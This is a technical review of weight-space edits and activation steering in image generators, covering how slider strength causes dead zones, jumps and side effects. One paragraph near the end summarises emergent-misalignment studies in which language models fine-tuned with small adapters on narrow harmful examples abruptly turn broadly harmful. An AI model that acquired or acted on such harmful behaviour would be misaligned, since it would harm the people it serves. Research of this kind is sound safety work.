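Adding random noise to the weights rarely has a recognisable effect on the pictures, as Feng and colleagues found with FLUX.1, so researchers search for directions in which changing the weights does have one. In *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing* (2021), Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko used three methods to search StyleGAN2 one layer at a time.

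- The optimisation method trains 64 directions together with a second network. That network sees a picture before and after a shift and has to work out which direction was used and how far the weights moved.
- The spectrum method looks for the 64 directions that change the pictures most, as measured by LPIPS, for a given small change in the weights.
- The hybrid method runs the optimisation search using only combinations of the directions that the spectrum method found.

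A person then looked through the results and kept the directions that had a clear effect and left the pictures realistic. In one layer of a horse generator, the hybrid method's 64 directions gave six distinct effects, including changes to belly size and the distance between the legs. Directions in early layers mostly changed overall geometry, those in middle layers changed parts of the object, and those in the last layers changed colour and lighting.

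This selection favours smooth directions. The second network can estimate the size of a shift only if the picture keeps changing as the shift grows, and a person is likely to reject a sequence that suddenly breaks. The selected directions are therefore weak evidence of how a typical direction behaves.

Cherepkov and colleagues also tested whether moving the latent code, which is the seed in a GAN, could have the same effect as changing the weights. For a direction that enlarges car wheels, they searched for a shift h that minimises

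average over z of ‖G(z + h; θ) − G(z; θ + Δθ)‖²

A search for a single shift h that would reproduce the larger wheels for every seed failed, whether h was added to the seed, to StyleGAN2's transformed version of the seed, or to the activations entering the edited layer. The failure with activations is the easiest to explain, because a constant shift moves the layer's output equally in every picture, while the effect of a weight change depends on the activations. For any particular car, though, some other seed might still give the same car with larger wheels.

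For diffusion models, researchers usually train the direction. In *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), a LoRA learns from opposed prompts. If ε(c) is the original network's noise prediction for a general prompt c, such as "person", the LoRA learns to change that prediction to

ε(c) + η · Σ_p [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)]

Here c₊ and c₋ describe opposite ends of an attribute, such as old and young, and η sets the strength of the change during training. The sum runs over properties p that should stay the same, such as a list of races. An age slider also changed the person's race or gender in 36 percent of pictures without this list and in 10 percent with it. For attributes that are hard to describe in words, the LoRA can learn from pairs of pictures instead.

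After training, the user can also set a negative strength, which pushes the attribute the other way. Training sets a target only for the LoRA at full strength (or at +1 and −1 when it uses picture pairs), so half the strength doesn't necessarily produce half the effect.

Directions can also come from a large collection of related models. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes about 65,000 LoRAs for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained to draw one person's face. Each LoRA's roughly 100,000 weights make it a point in a space of 100,000 dimensions. The researchers reduced this space to its 1,000 main directions of variation, then fitted a flat boundary between two groups of models, for example those of people with and without a certain facial feature. Moving a model's weights at right angles to the boundary adds or removes the feature in every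 picture the model makes of that person.

### How far a direction can go

Pictures often stay good after quite large shifts along a well-chosen direction, but the usable range can be larger one way than the other. Cherepkov and colleagues measured FID (higher is worse) for StyleGAN2, using 50,000 generated pictures at each strength. Shrinking a car's wheels raised FID much faster than enlarging them. They suggest this is because the training photographs include cars with big wheels but none without wheels. They judged the pictures to be of high quality even at the extremes.

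FID is an imperfect guide to where the usable range ends, because it gets worse when pictures are unusual as well as when they are broken. Gandikota and colleagues found an example with a slider meant to repair distorted objects in Stable Diffusion XL. In 80 percent of pairs, most raters found the repaired picture more realistic, but FID improved when the slider moved towards more distortion.

At high strength, Concept Sliders tend to change more than the intended attribute. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) reports that pictures changed at a good rate as the strength rose, but that the subject's identity changed significantly at the upper end. Concept Sliders also produced caricatures when applied to the customised face models, making one man chubby and baby-like.

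The directions from the 65,000 models preserved identity better than Concept Sliders did. For the "chubby" edit, the two methods changed the CLIP score by almost the same amount (2.21 for Concept Sliders and 2.16 for the model-derived direction), but similarity to the original face was 0.33 with Concept Sliders and 0.45 with the model-derived direction. The experimenters set the strength of both edits by the largest value found among the training models. This limit kept the model-derived edits near weights that training had produced, so the comparison did not test those directions at higher strengths.

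Gandikota and colleagues could use higher LoRA strengths when they ran the first part of denoising with the original weights and then switched the LoRA on. This preserved the layout but weakened the edit at any given strength. The best compromise was to switch at timestep 750 to 850, counting down from 1,000, so the original weights handled the first 15 to 25 percent of the noise schedule.

These results concern groups of pictures, and a smooth average can hide jumps in individual ones. Gandikota and colleagues report that an eye-size slider smoothly increased the average eye area to 2.75 times its original value. But the average would also rise in a straight line if each face switched abruptly from small eyes to large ones, as long as the strengths at which they switched were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cherepkov and colleagues compared original and shifted pictures for 1,600 seeds and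 20 strengths, which could have revealed large jumps in individual pictures, but they averaged the differences to find which parts of the picture the edit affected.

### Uneven response

Work from 2025 and 2026 measures individual sweeps more closely. Most of it adds a slider for edit strength to editing models, which change an existing picture to follow an instruction such as "make it winter". *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults: dead zones, where moving the slider has almost no effect; jumps, where a small movement has a large effect; and reversals, where moving forward partly undoes the edit.

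One study tested seven sliders on 300 edits, making a series of pictures at 11 strengths for each edit. It measured the distance between pictures at neighbouring strengths using DreamSim, a network trained on human judgements of similarity, then divided the standard deviation of the ten distances by their average. A series with even steps scores 0, and one with all its change in a single step scores 3. The sliders' average scores ranged from 0.65 to 1.38. SliderEdit, which scales a LoRA, scored 1.20. A series would get that score if one step made up about 46 percent of the total distance and the other nine shared the rest equally.

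Firefly Tune, a commercial slider from Adobe, had the highest score. In one example, which added snow to a scene, an automatic judge's estimate of whether the edit had happened jumped from 0 to 1 near the end of the slider's range. Because Firefly Tune is closed-source, we can't tell whether a weight change caused the jump.

A slider that hardly changes the picture can also have even steps, so a low score is not always a good sign. How often the picture reverses also depends on the measure. By LPIPS, the picture moved back towards the original in 25 percent of SliderEdit's steps, but by DreamSim it almost never did. Some of the apparent reversals may be small changes in detail that have little effect on the DreamSim score.

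Uneven steps are to be expected when s scales weights in many layers at once. For two linear layers, the output is

(W₂ + sΔW₂)(W₁ + sΔW₁)h = W₂W₁h + s(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁)h + s²ΔW₂ΔW₁h

The last term grows with the square of s, and each additional layer can add a higher power. For example, if ten layers each multiply a signal by 1 + s, the signal grows to 9 times its size at s = 0.25, 58 times at 0.5, 269 times at 0.75 and 1,024 times at 1. About three-quarters of the growth comes in the last quarter of the range, even though the curve is smooth. Real networks contain normalisation steps that limit such growth, but they also contain nonlinear steps, and the sampler runs the whole network repeatedly.

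*SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes abrupt changes partly to the size of the LoRA's largest gain, the most it can amplify any input. SliderEdit trains a LoRA to cancel the requested edit, so the full edit appears at strength 0 and disappears at strength 1. According to Zarei and colleagues, longer training makes the LoRA better at cancelling the edit but also increases this gain, until the LoRA acts like a switch. They added a penalty on the gain and two more that push the result midway between any two strengths towards the average of the results at those strengths.

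On 285 edits with eight strengths each, the gain penalty alone raised the evenness score from 0.726 to 0.796, and all three penalties together raised it to 0.839. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the score multiplies evenness by the overall strength of the edit. A stronger edit can therefore score higher without being smoother. Plotting the largest step in each sweep against the LoRA's gain would be a more direct test.

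Serrano-Lozano and colleagues trained a LoRA to make the DreamSim distance from the original picture grow in proportion to s. They then remapped the slider by choosing strengths that made the remaining steps more even. They also applied the remapping to SliderEdit.

| Slider | Unevenness by DreamSim | Unevenness by TPIPS | Steps where the edit appeared to weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliderEdit, equal steps in s | 1.20 | 0.433 | 4.7% |
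| SliderEdit, remapped | 0.87 | 0.429 | 6.3% |
| UniSlider, equal steps in s | 0.87 | 0.407 | 5.3% |
| UniSlider, remapped | 0.65 | 0.372 | 4.6% |

TPIPS is another learned measure of visual distance, which played no part in the training or remapping. By that measure, remapping hardly helped SliderEdit.

Remapping can help distinguish a steep slope from a jump. Choosing strengths closer together will reveal intermediate pictures on a steep slope but not at a jump, where none exist. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues made one sweep fine enough to check this, with 51 strengths for a single edit. The picture's distance from the original followed an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle. They could find a strength at which the picture was halfway between the original and the full edit, so the middle was a steep slope and not a jump. But they had trained this LoRA to change the picture evenly, which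 makes it a poor test for jumps.

The choice of distance measure also matters. In a test with 15 people, DreamSim distances correlated at 0.86 with human judgements of how much an edit had changed a picture, compared with 0.74 for plain pixel differences. But in an edit meant to inflate a ball, DreamSim distances showed steady progress because a white patch had turned red, while a person would have seen a dead zone because the ball was still flat.

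Some measures of smoothness can miss jumps altogether. *FlowSlider* (2026) takes three neighbouring pictures, A, B and C, and computes

(d(A, B) + d(B, C) − d(A, C)) / d(A, C)

where d is the LPIPS distance. The result is 0 when B lies directly on the way from A to C, and the worst value in the sweep becomes its score. But if A and B are identical and C is a completely different picture, the result is also 0. The formula detects detours, not large steps.

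### Between two fine-tuned models

Mixing the weights of two models is another such sweep. The mixture (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B equals θ_A + s(θ_B − θ_A), so the direction of the change is the difference between the two models' weights. For image generators, most of the evidence shows that such mixtures can still produce good pictures. It doesn't establish that the picture from a single seed changes smoothly as s increases.

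Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined copies of a model saved at different points in the same training run (*Linear Combination of Saved Checkpoints Makes Consistency and Diffusion Models Better*). They searched for the best proportions and found a mixture that needed 9 network evaluations per picture to match the quality the original model reached with 15. The search would have rejected poor mixtures, so this result does not show that every mixture works.

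*Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains* (2020) mixes the weights of a GAN with those of a copy fine-tuned on different pictures, in a proportion set separately for each layer. In the version it describes, layers up to a chosen resolution come entirely from the fine-tuned copy and the rest come from the original, so it does not test intermediate strengths of the weight change.

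The same method gives more relevant examples when applied to customised models of 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. With the seed fixed, it made a small golden retriever bigger and turned a red van into a sports car. These are selected pictures, with no measured distance for each step.

*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reports that mixing two LoRA-tuned versions of a language model with opposite styles raised the style score smoothly. The mixtures predicted text at least as well as the worse of the two versions. In all these cases the models share a starting point or a training run, so the results may not extend to generators trained separately.

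### An apparent switch between faces

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) makes the clearest claim of a jump. Fraser trained a LoRA to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw faces resembling Marilyn Monroe without using her name or photographs. The model itself generated the training pictures from descriptions such as "platinum blonde" and "beauty mark". Over four rounds, Fraser selected the closest likenesses and trained a new LoRA on them.

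Fraser then tried the finished LoRA at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on three seeds. At 0.25 the portraits were generic, with a little added glamour, and at 0.5 they looked somewhat like Monroe. Between 0.5 and 0.75 the faces seemed to switch identity. One seed produced a face with mixed features at 0.5 and a very different, Monroe-like face at 0.75. Fraser concluded that identities have sharp boundaries.

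Fifteen pictures at five widely spaced strengths cannot support that conclusion, because a steep slope and a jump would look the same. Resemblance to Monroe could follow a smooth S-shaped curve centred on s = 0.625, rising from 5 percent at 0.5 to 95 percent at 0.75, or it could make the same rise between 0.624 and 0.626. Fraser's five strengths would give nearly the same pictures in both cases. Steps of 0.01 would make the difference obvious. Resemblance would rise by no more than about 6 percentage points per step on the first curve, while almost all the change on the second would fall in one or two steps.

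The mixed face at 0.5 is also mild evidence against a clean switch, since it shows that an intermediate face exists. Fraser measured how similar the faces were with a recognition network, but reports only the average (0.396) and maximum (0.932) over pairs from the whole set. Those figures combine different seeds and strengths, so they do not measure how much any face changed between 0.5 and 0.75.

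A sound test would use hundreds of seeds and plot each one separately, because different seeds may switch at different strengths. It would start by raising the strength in steps of about 0.01, measure the perceptual distance between neighbouring pictures, and try intermediate strengths wherever that distance was large. If the change is steep but smooth, halving the step roughly halves the distance, whereas at a jump one of the two half-steps still has nearly all of it. For faces, the test should also measure identity with a recognition network, because a general distance such as DreamSim might mainly reflect hair or lighting.

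The test also needs to compare the LoRA with random directions applied to the same layers, with the same rank and relative size. A random direction may hardly change the picture at that size, so a second comparison should increase its strength until the total change in the picture matches the LoRA's. If random directions produced equally abrupt steps, the switch would reflect the generator's general sensitivity and not a boundary around Monroe's face. The 51-step sweep by Serrano-Lozano and colleagues meets some of these conditions, with fixed noise, fine steps and a perceptual distance, but it covers one edit and has no random control. How a smooth weight change could abruptly change the picture from a fixed seed is a separate question, which depends on how the sampler responds to small differences.

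In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained language models with small adapters on narrow sets of harmful examples and also found a sudden change, in this case to broadly harmful behaviour. They mainly varied training time, which changes the direction of ΔW as well as its size, whereas turning up a fixed LoRA changes only the size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the harmful behaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the harm almost at once in those experiments.

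## Changing activations during generation, and why the results can look strange

In its simplest form, activation steering replaces an activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v, the steering vector, is a fixed direction and α is the strength. Setting α to 0 gives back the original generator exactly. Fixed vectors can achieve a lot. In six image models, they reproduced at least 90 percent of the measured improvement that reinforcement learning had produced by changing weights. But only a limited range of strengths is useful, and beyond it pictures become garbled or lose their subject.

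The effect of a given α also depends on how the method handles guidance. As shown earlier, guidance leaves a shift unchanged if it affects the prompted and unprompted predictions equally, but multiplies it by w if it affects only the prompted one. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) steers only the prompted prediction. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) adds the shift to the prompted pass in Stable Diffusion XL and subtracts it from the unprompted one, which multiplies it by 2w − 1. With w = 5, the three choices multiply the shift by 1, 5 and 9, so α values from different papers are not comparable.

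### Differences of averages

Researchers usually find v by running the generator on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract one set's average from the other's. *CASteer* (2025) does this separately for every cross-attention layer and every denoising step. *SHIFT* reports that in FLUX.1, a vector computed at the first step works about as well when reused at all the others.

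*SHIFT* used 135 pairs of prompts to find vectors for nudity, then subtracted them from the text tokens in FLUX.1-schnell. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 612 to 105. FID on ordinary captions barely changed, from 31.63 to 31.91. The same vectors reduced the count from 605 to 156 in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 28 steps instead of 4. Vectors computed from FLUX.1-dev itself reduced it to 152.

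An average difference can still be a poor choice of vector. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) started from models that reinforcement learning had already improved, for example at writing legible text. They froze the version of each model from before that training and added vectors to the outputs of its blocks. The vectors were the same for every prompt, seed and position, but could differ between blocks, between text and image tokens, between early and late steps, and between the two guidance passes where a model has them. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 188 vectors containing 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they were imitating.

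One set of vectors came from averaging the activation differences between the original and improved models. The other was trained until the steered model's velocity predictions matched the improved model's. The table gives the share of the improvement that each set recovered.

| Model | Skill or score that training improved | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
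| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore (predicted human preference) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| The same, trained without a penalty for drifting from the original | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 (predicted human preference) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

For PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. For legible text, they mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones gave 96 percent of the fitted vectors' gain on its own. Averaging measures how the activations differ, but not how that difference will affect later blocks.

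In one study, 25 raters agreed with the automatic scores. They preferred pictures from the fitted vectors to the original model's in 60 to 64 percent of comparisons, and to the retrained model's in about half. Steering seems to work best for things the generator can already do. The vectors did less well with six fictional people whom LoRAs had taught the model to draw. Fixed vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more.

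### The bottleneck of a U-Net

In older diffusion models, researchers often apply v to the bottleneck, the middle of the U-Net, where the image's height and width are smallest. The bottleneck's activations are known as h-space. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) credits Kwon and colleagues with introducing h-space, and lists linearity and consistency across denoising steps among its useful properties. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) illustrates the linearity by adding a difference vector that makes one face smile to another picture's bottleneck activations.

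The usual method, called Asyrp, also changes the sampler. Ignoring any fresh noise, each step computes

next state = √α_(t−1) · (estimated clean image) + (remaining noise)

where α_t sets the proportions of image and noise, as before, and has nothing to do with the steering strength. Both terms come from the same noise prediction. If steering moves that prediction by δ, the terms move in opposite directions and nearly cancel. With α_t = 0.50 and α_(t−1) = 0.52, the first moves by −0.72δ and the second by +0.69δ, which leaves −0.03δ. Asyrp uses the steered prediction only for the first term, so the shift at that step is about 25 times larger. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports that Asyrp amplifies edits but that they also work without it, presumably because the small shifts add up over many steps.

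*FLUID* (2025) uses bottleneck steering to replace a person's identity in a photograph. But *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that not all the information passes through the bottleneck. The shortcuts between the two halves of the U-Net carry the rest, so the bottleneck doesn't fully determine the picture. Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck to steer.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

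Because one neuron can carry several concepts, it is a clumsy handle for any one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, trained on a generator's recorded activations, that looks for cleaner handles. (It is unrelated to the autoencoder that compresses images into latents.) It approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

The vectors f are the features, and they are the same for every picture. The amounts s depend on h, and training makes nearly all of them zero. There are more features than channels, so each feature can specialise. To steer, the user adds a multiple of one feature, so v = f_i.

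Surkov and colleagues trained such autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, with 5,120 features per block and 160 active at a time. They transferred features from the run generating one picture into the run generating another, for example from a picture of a pig into one of a rabbit. Across nine kinds of edit, transferring features gave finer control over what carried over than transferring neurons or whole activation vectors. Features from one block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, while features from another worked best for changing colour, background and style.

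An autoencoder may offer thousands of features, and the user has to find the right one. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for it by text. For each feature, the method takes the 64 image patches that activate it most and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text. A search for "red dress" retrieves the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of that phrase. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" first focuses the search on the colour, and this retrieved better features on average with every autoencoder tested.

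The benchmark had 1,000 cases covering 100 attributes such as colours, materials and patterns. Each test added one feature's direction to the activations inside the outline of the target object and left the prompt and seed unchanged. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also steered with the full activation difference between the original picture and one generated from the edited prompt. The best single features achieved 86 percent of this method's gain in SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78 percent in Nitro-1-PixArt.

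Those percentages probably overstate somewhat how well the features work, because SigLIP 2 was used to choose the feature, pick the best strength for each case and score the result. The edits also spread beyond the outline. In SANA-Sprint, with the most effective autoencoder, the area outside the object changed by an LPIPS of 0.166, slightly more than the reference's 0.147. A mask limits where the vector is added, but attention then spreads its effect to other positions.

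An autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately and still not be useful for steering. One of the 150 that Xu and colleagues trained reproduced 99.97 percent of the variation in the activations but used only 1.5 percent of its features.

### Maps from one distribution to another

Adding the same vector to every activation moves the average but leaves the spread unchanged. If the activations for the target style are less spread out, some of the shifted values will land where the network rarely or never has values. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore replace the shift with a straight-line map for each activation a:

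T(a) = ωa + β

They record activation values from prompts with and without the style, sort both lists, pair the values in order, and fit ω and β in T(a) = ωa + β to the pairs. If the source values have mean 0 and spread 2, and the target values have mean 3 and spread 1, the fit gives ω = 0.5 and β = 3. A source value of 4, which is two spreads above its mean, then maps to 5, which is two spreads above the target mean. A constant shift of 3 would move it to 7, four spreads above the target mean. The strength λ mixes the old and new values as (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so λ = 1 always means a complete move to the target distribution.

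For six styles, including anime and watercolour, Rodríguez and colleagues learned maps from 2,048 captions and tested them on 512 others. In a four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as having the style rose from about 12 to 95 percent at λ = 1. The pictures kept about 80 percent of their similarity to the original prompt. A constant shift found by a classifier also scored well on both measures, but it needed a different strength in each model, 2 in Stable Diffusion XL and 1 in FLUX.1-schnell. In the example pictures, it also exaggerated the style and distorted the subject. For style, then, the maps are better mainly because their strength is predictable and, judging by the examples, because their pictures are cleaner.

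Fitting the maps one layer at a time ignores how each map affects later layers. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore train the maps for all layers together, and they report better style control than with earlier methods.

### What happens as the strength rises

Weak steering often has no visible effect. Stronger steering makes the intended change, and steering beyond that point mainly adds side effects until the picture breaks down. Side effects can also begin long before the intended change is complete. When *SHIFT* removes Snoopy from FLUX.1-schnell, the intended change and the side effects grow together. The CLIP column measures how much the pictures still resemble Snoopy. The other columns give the FID between steered and unsteered pictures of other subjects, which measures how much steering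 changes those pictures, not how much quality they lose.

| Strength | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, drift | Dogs, drift | Legislators, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| 15 | 21.5 | 45.8 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 51.7 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 62.3 | 41.1 | 50.1 |

The unsteered model's Snoopy score is 28.0, so the row for strength 0 does not show the original model. The method also steers the prompt's summary vector, and it was probably still doing so at strength 0. Pictures of legislators changed about as much as pictures of dogs, even though legislators have nothing to do with Snoopy. The CLIP score for legislators fell only from 21.9 to 20.7, which suggests most pictures still showed legislators, though different ones.

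The intended effect can also grow unevenly as steering gets stronger. Before steering, people found glasses in 93.2 percent of a set of FLUX.1-schnell pictures. Steering against glasses reduced this to 86.3 percent at strength 10, 78.9 at 20 and 52.2 at 30, so the last increase removed more glasses than the first two together. Extra strength can also fail to increase the effect. When Xu and colleagues steered a dress towards red, doubling the shift from 15 to 30 percent of the typical activation length made the dress no redder by their measure, but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

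Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, offer a geometric reason for uneven responses. They generated pictures in FLUX.1 from prompts for ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, always with the same starting noise, and recorded what block 18 contributed at each stage. The move to a middle stage was typically about 45 degrees or more off the straight line between the first and last stages, since its sideways part was more than 0.7 of its length. If v simply increased curliness, the middle stages would lie on that line.

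A vector from straight to coily hair therefore misses wavy hair. In Butt and colleagues' example pictures, the hair stays straight as the strength rises and then abruptly turns curly, and a young face suddenly becomes elderly. They replaced the line with a fitted curve, so that the direction of the shift depends on how far along the concept the picture already is, and this produced the middle stages. In one-step FLUX.1-schnell, FID against pictures prompted directly for each stage was 28.6 with the curve and 47.9 with the line. When both were fitted on only the first three stages and extended to all five, the line overshot, produced visible artefacts and scored 89.1, while the curve scored 61.7.

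Like most of the LoRA sweeps described earlier, these examples are too coarse to show whether the switch is a true jump or a steep slope. The difference in FID also appears with a single denoising step, so repeated denoising cannot be its only cause.

At high strength, steering probably contributes to breakdown by shrinking the original signal's share of the activation. Suppose αv is at right angles to h and the next block normalises their sum to a fixed length. The original signal keeps 96 percent of its strength when αv is 0.3 times as long as h, 71 percent when the two are equally long, and 32 percent when αv is three times as long. The content of the picture fades even though steering has subtracted nothing from it. This fits a result from Rodríguez and colleagues, who tried to remove objects such as a pink elephant with a constant shift. The shift worked only at high strength, and by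 then the pictures had lost the rest of what the prompt asked for.

The safe range depends on the model. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) blends activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. For FLUX.1-dev, it sets the strength to 0.2 by default and caps it at 1 to reduce garbling. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the default is 0.5, and values above 1 are allowed. A constant vector also changes pictures that don't need steering. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), stronger steering degraded pictures with and without the targeted concept by similar amounts. The usual remedy is a gate like those in CARE and AdaVD, described earlier.

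### Network bending

Artists often want the results that other users of steering try to avoid. *Network Bending* (Broad, Leymarie and Grierson, 2021) treats each channel of a GAN's activations as a small greyscale picture and applies ordinary image operations to it before passing it to the next layer. The operations include rotating, reflecting, shifting and scaling the picture, multiplying or inverting its values, setting values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and thickening or thinning bright shapes. The user can apply an operation to all of a layer's channels, a random selection or a chosen group.

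Changing one channel usually does little because other channels have similar effects, so Broad and colleagues group channels that are active in similar places. For each layer of StyleGAN2, they trained a small network on activation maps from 1,000 generated pictures. The network compresses each map to ten numbers, and a standard clustering method then groups channels with similar numbers. Without labels, this method found groups that control the eyes, the nose, the overall face, skin texture and contrast. When they zeroed the eye group in layer 5, the generator put skin where the eyes would have been.

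The same operation has very different effects in different layers, the same pattern Cherepkov and colleagues found for weight changes in StyleGAN2. Bending the early layers, which work on small, coarse grids, moves or deforms whole parts of a face, while bending the late ones mostly alters texture, highlights and contrast. Broad and colleagues show this with examples but do not measure it. The artwork *Teratome* disrupts the earliest layers of a face generator, and the later layers turn the corrupted shapes into sharply detailed portraits with impossible anatomy. Another artwork, *Disembodied Gaze*, zeroes every group in layer 5 except the one for eyes. The eyes come out perfectly, surrounded by a field of something like hair and skin.

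Rotating the activations shows why such results are hard to predict. StyleGAN2's later layers were trained on upright faces, so they add upright details to a rotated layout. If they all treated every orientation alike, the whole picture would rotate. Broad and colleagues note that StyleGAN2's successor, StyleGAN3, was designed to carry shifts or rotations of the activations through to the picture consistently.

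A later version of the technique learns the operation instead of having the artist choose it. In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023) inserted a small trainable network between two layers of a GAN trained only on butterflies, and froze everything else. They trained the insert briefly to make the pictures match a prompt such as "3D rendering of ghost eating pomegranate", as measured by CLIP. Some inserts also received each position's coordinates, which let them draw different things in different places, and others could rearrange the activations spatially. The pictures mix the requested subject with butterflies, whose outline remains visible to varying degrees. Aldegheri and colleagues call the effect uncanny and attribute it to the tension between the GAN's original training objective and the new one, though this is their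 own description rather than the result of a test with viewers.

### Why altered generators surprise people

The best-tested explanation for side effects on unrelated subjects is that one unit often serves several concepts. In the experiment described earlier, zeroing 23 neurons identified with Van Gogh also damaged unrelated concepts. Surkov and colleagues got finer control from sparse features than from neurons, which also supports this explanation. A unit's role can also stay hidden until someone changes the unit in the right way. In a church generator, Broad and colleagues found a group of channels that seemed to do almost nothing when zeroed, but a different operation on the same group removed the trees and revealed the building behind them.

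Experiments also show that the network can turn one constant shift into a different change for every prompt. Meral and colleagues explain how with a single attention head. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text, and steering adds the same vector δ to every text key. If everything else stays fixed, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · e^(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image token's query and d is its length. An image token that gives 10 percent of its attention to the text has odds of 1 to 9. If its query lines up with δ well enough to triple those odds, the share rises to 25 percent. A token whose query is at right angles to δ stays at 10 percent. Queries depend on the prompt and on the position in the picture, so the same vector acts strongly in one place and not at all in another.

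To test the route from text to image, Meral and colleagues kept the steering on but gave the image tokens the unsteered text keys and values. Only 20.5 percent of the improvement in legible text remained, and 10.5 percent of the improvement in PickScore. When they blocked the opposite route, from image to text, at least 84 percent remained. These results concern useful changes in one model, but the same mechanism should apply to unwanted changes. The mechanism also resembles the earlier finding that units for doors add a door to a building but nothing to the sky.

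The strange but polished look of many altered pictures probably has another cause. Later layers receive combinations of activations that did not occur in training, and turn them into textures learned from ordinary pictures. *Teratome*, *Disembodied Gaze* and the ghostly butterflies all have this look, and so do the skirts that FLUX.1 covered in repetitive texture when random noise in its weights continued into the late denoising steps. Butt and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation. Their curve stayed closer than the line to the activations that real prompts produce, and its pictures were also closer to those the model makes from such prompts. But the curve also moved more accurately toward the requested attribute, which could explain part of the gain. A cleaner experiment would compare shifts of equal size, some leaving activations within their normal range and others pushing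 them outside it, and ask viewers which pictures look strange. The explanation doesn't cover every case, since a heavily pruned text encoder made Stable Diffusion 2 produce plain noise with no familiar textures.

It is also plausible that repeated denoising pulls a disturbed state back towards realistic pictures, but not towards the original one. The network learned to turn noisy images into likely ones, and has no record of the picture it would have made without the disturbance. This would explain why an altered diffusion model often produces a realistic picture of something else. Extra denoising steps had this effect on the pruned DiT-XL/2, making its pictures more realistic as a set but slightly less like the undamaged model's.

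Meral and colleagues' results are also compatible with this idea. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vectors applied only to the text tokens, only in the prompted pass and only in the first half of the steps still recovered 89.5 percent of the gain in legible text. The unsteered later steps evidently built on the altered state instead of undoing the change. But neither experiment isolates the pull, because the pruned network was damaged at every step and the vectors had been fitted to produce good pictures. The pull also can't explain all strange pictures, since GANs produce them in a single pass. A direct test would disturb the state once, finish generating with the original network, and measure at each later step whether the state becomes more typical for its noise level while the picture stays different from the original.

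## How a smooth change in the weights can make one image jump

In a generator built from smooth layers, the picture changes continuously as the weights change. If it seems to jump between two strengths of a weight change, some strength between them gives an intermediate picture. The picture changes so rapidly there mainly because the sampler can multiply a tiny difference many times between the first denoising step and the last. The intermediate strengths can therefore cover a range too narrow for any experiment to find.

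### How a small change grows

Write one denoising step as

z_s = F_s(z_(s−1); b)

where z_s is the state after step s, b is the strength of the weight change, and F_s combines the network with the sampler's update rule. Matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions are all continuous, which means that a small enough change in their input gives a small change in their output. A finite chain of continuous operations is also continuous. With the seed and prompt fixed, the finished state z_T is therefore a continuous function of b.

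Rounding is an exception, and so is any operation that keeps only the top-ranked values. BLOCK, the concept-removal method described earlier, adds a layer that keeps only 32 features active. When two features swap places at the cut-off, that layer's output can jump.

The slope of the finished picture follows from the chain rule. Let d_s be the rate at which z_s changes with b. Then

d_s = J_s d_(s−1) + g_s

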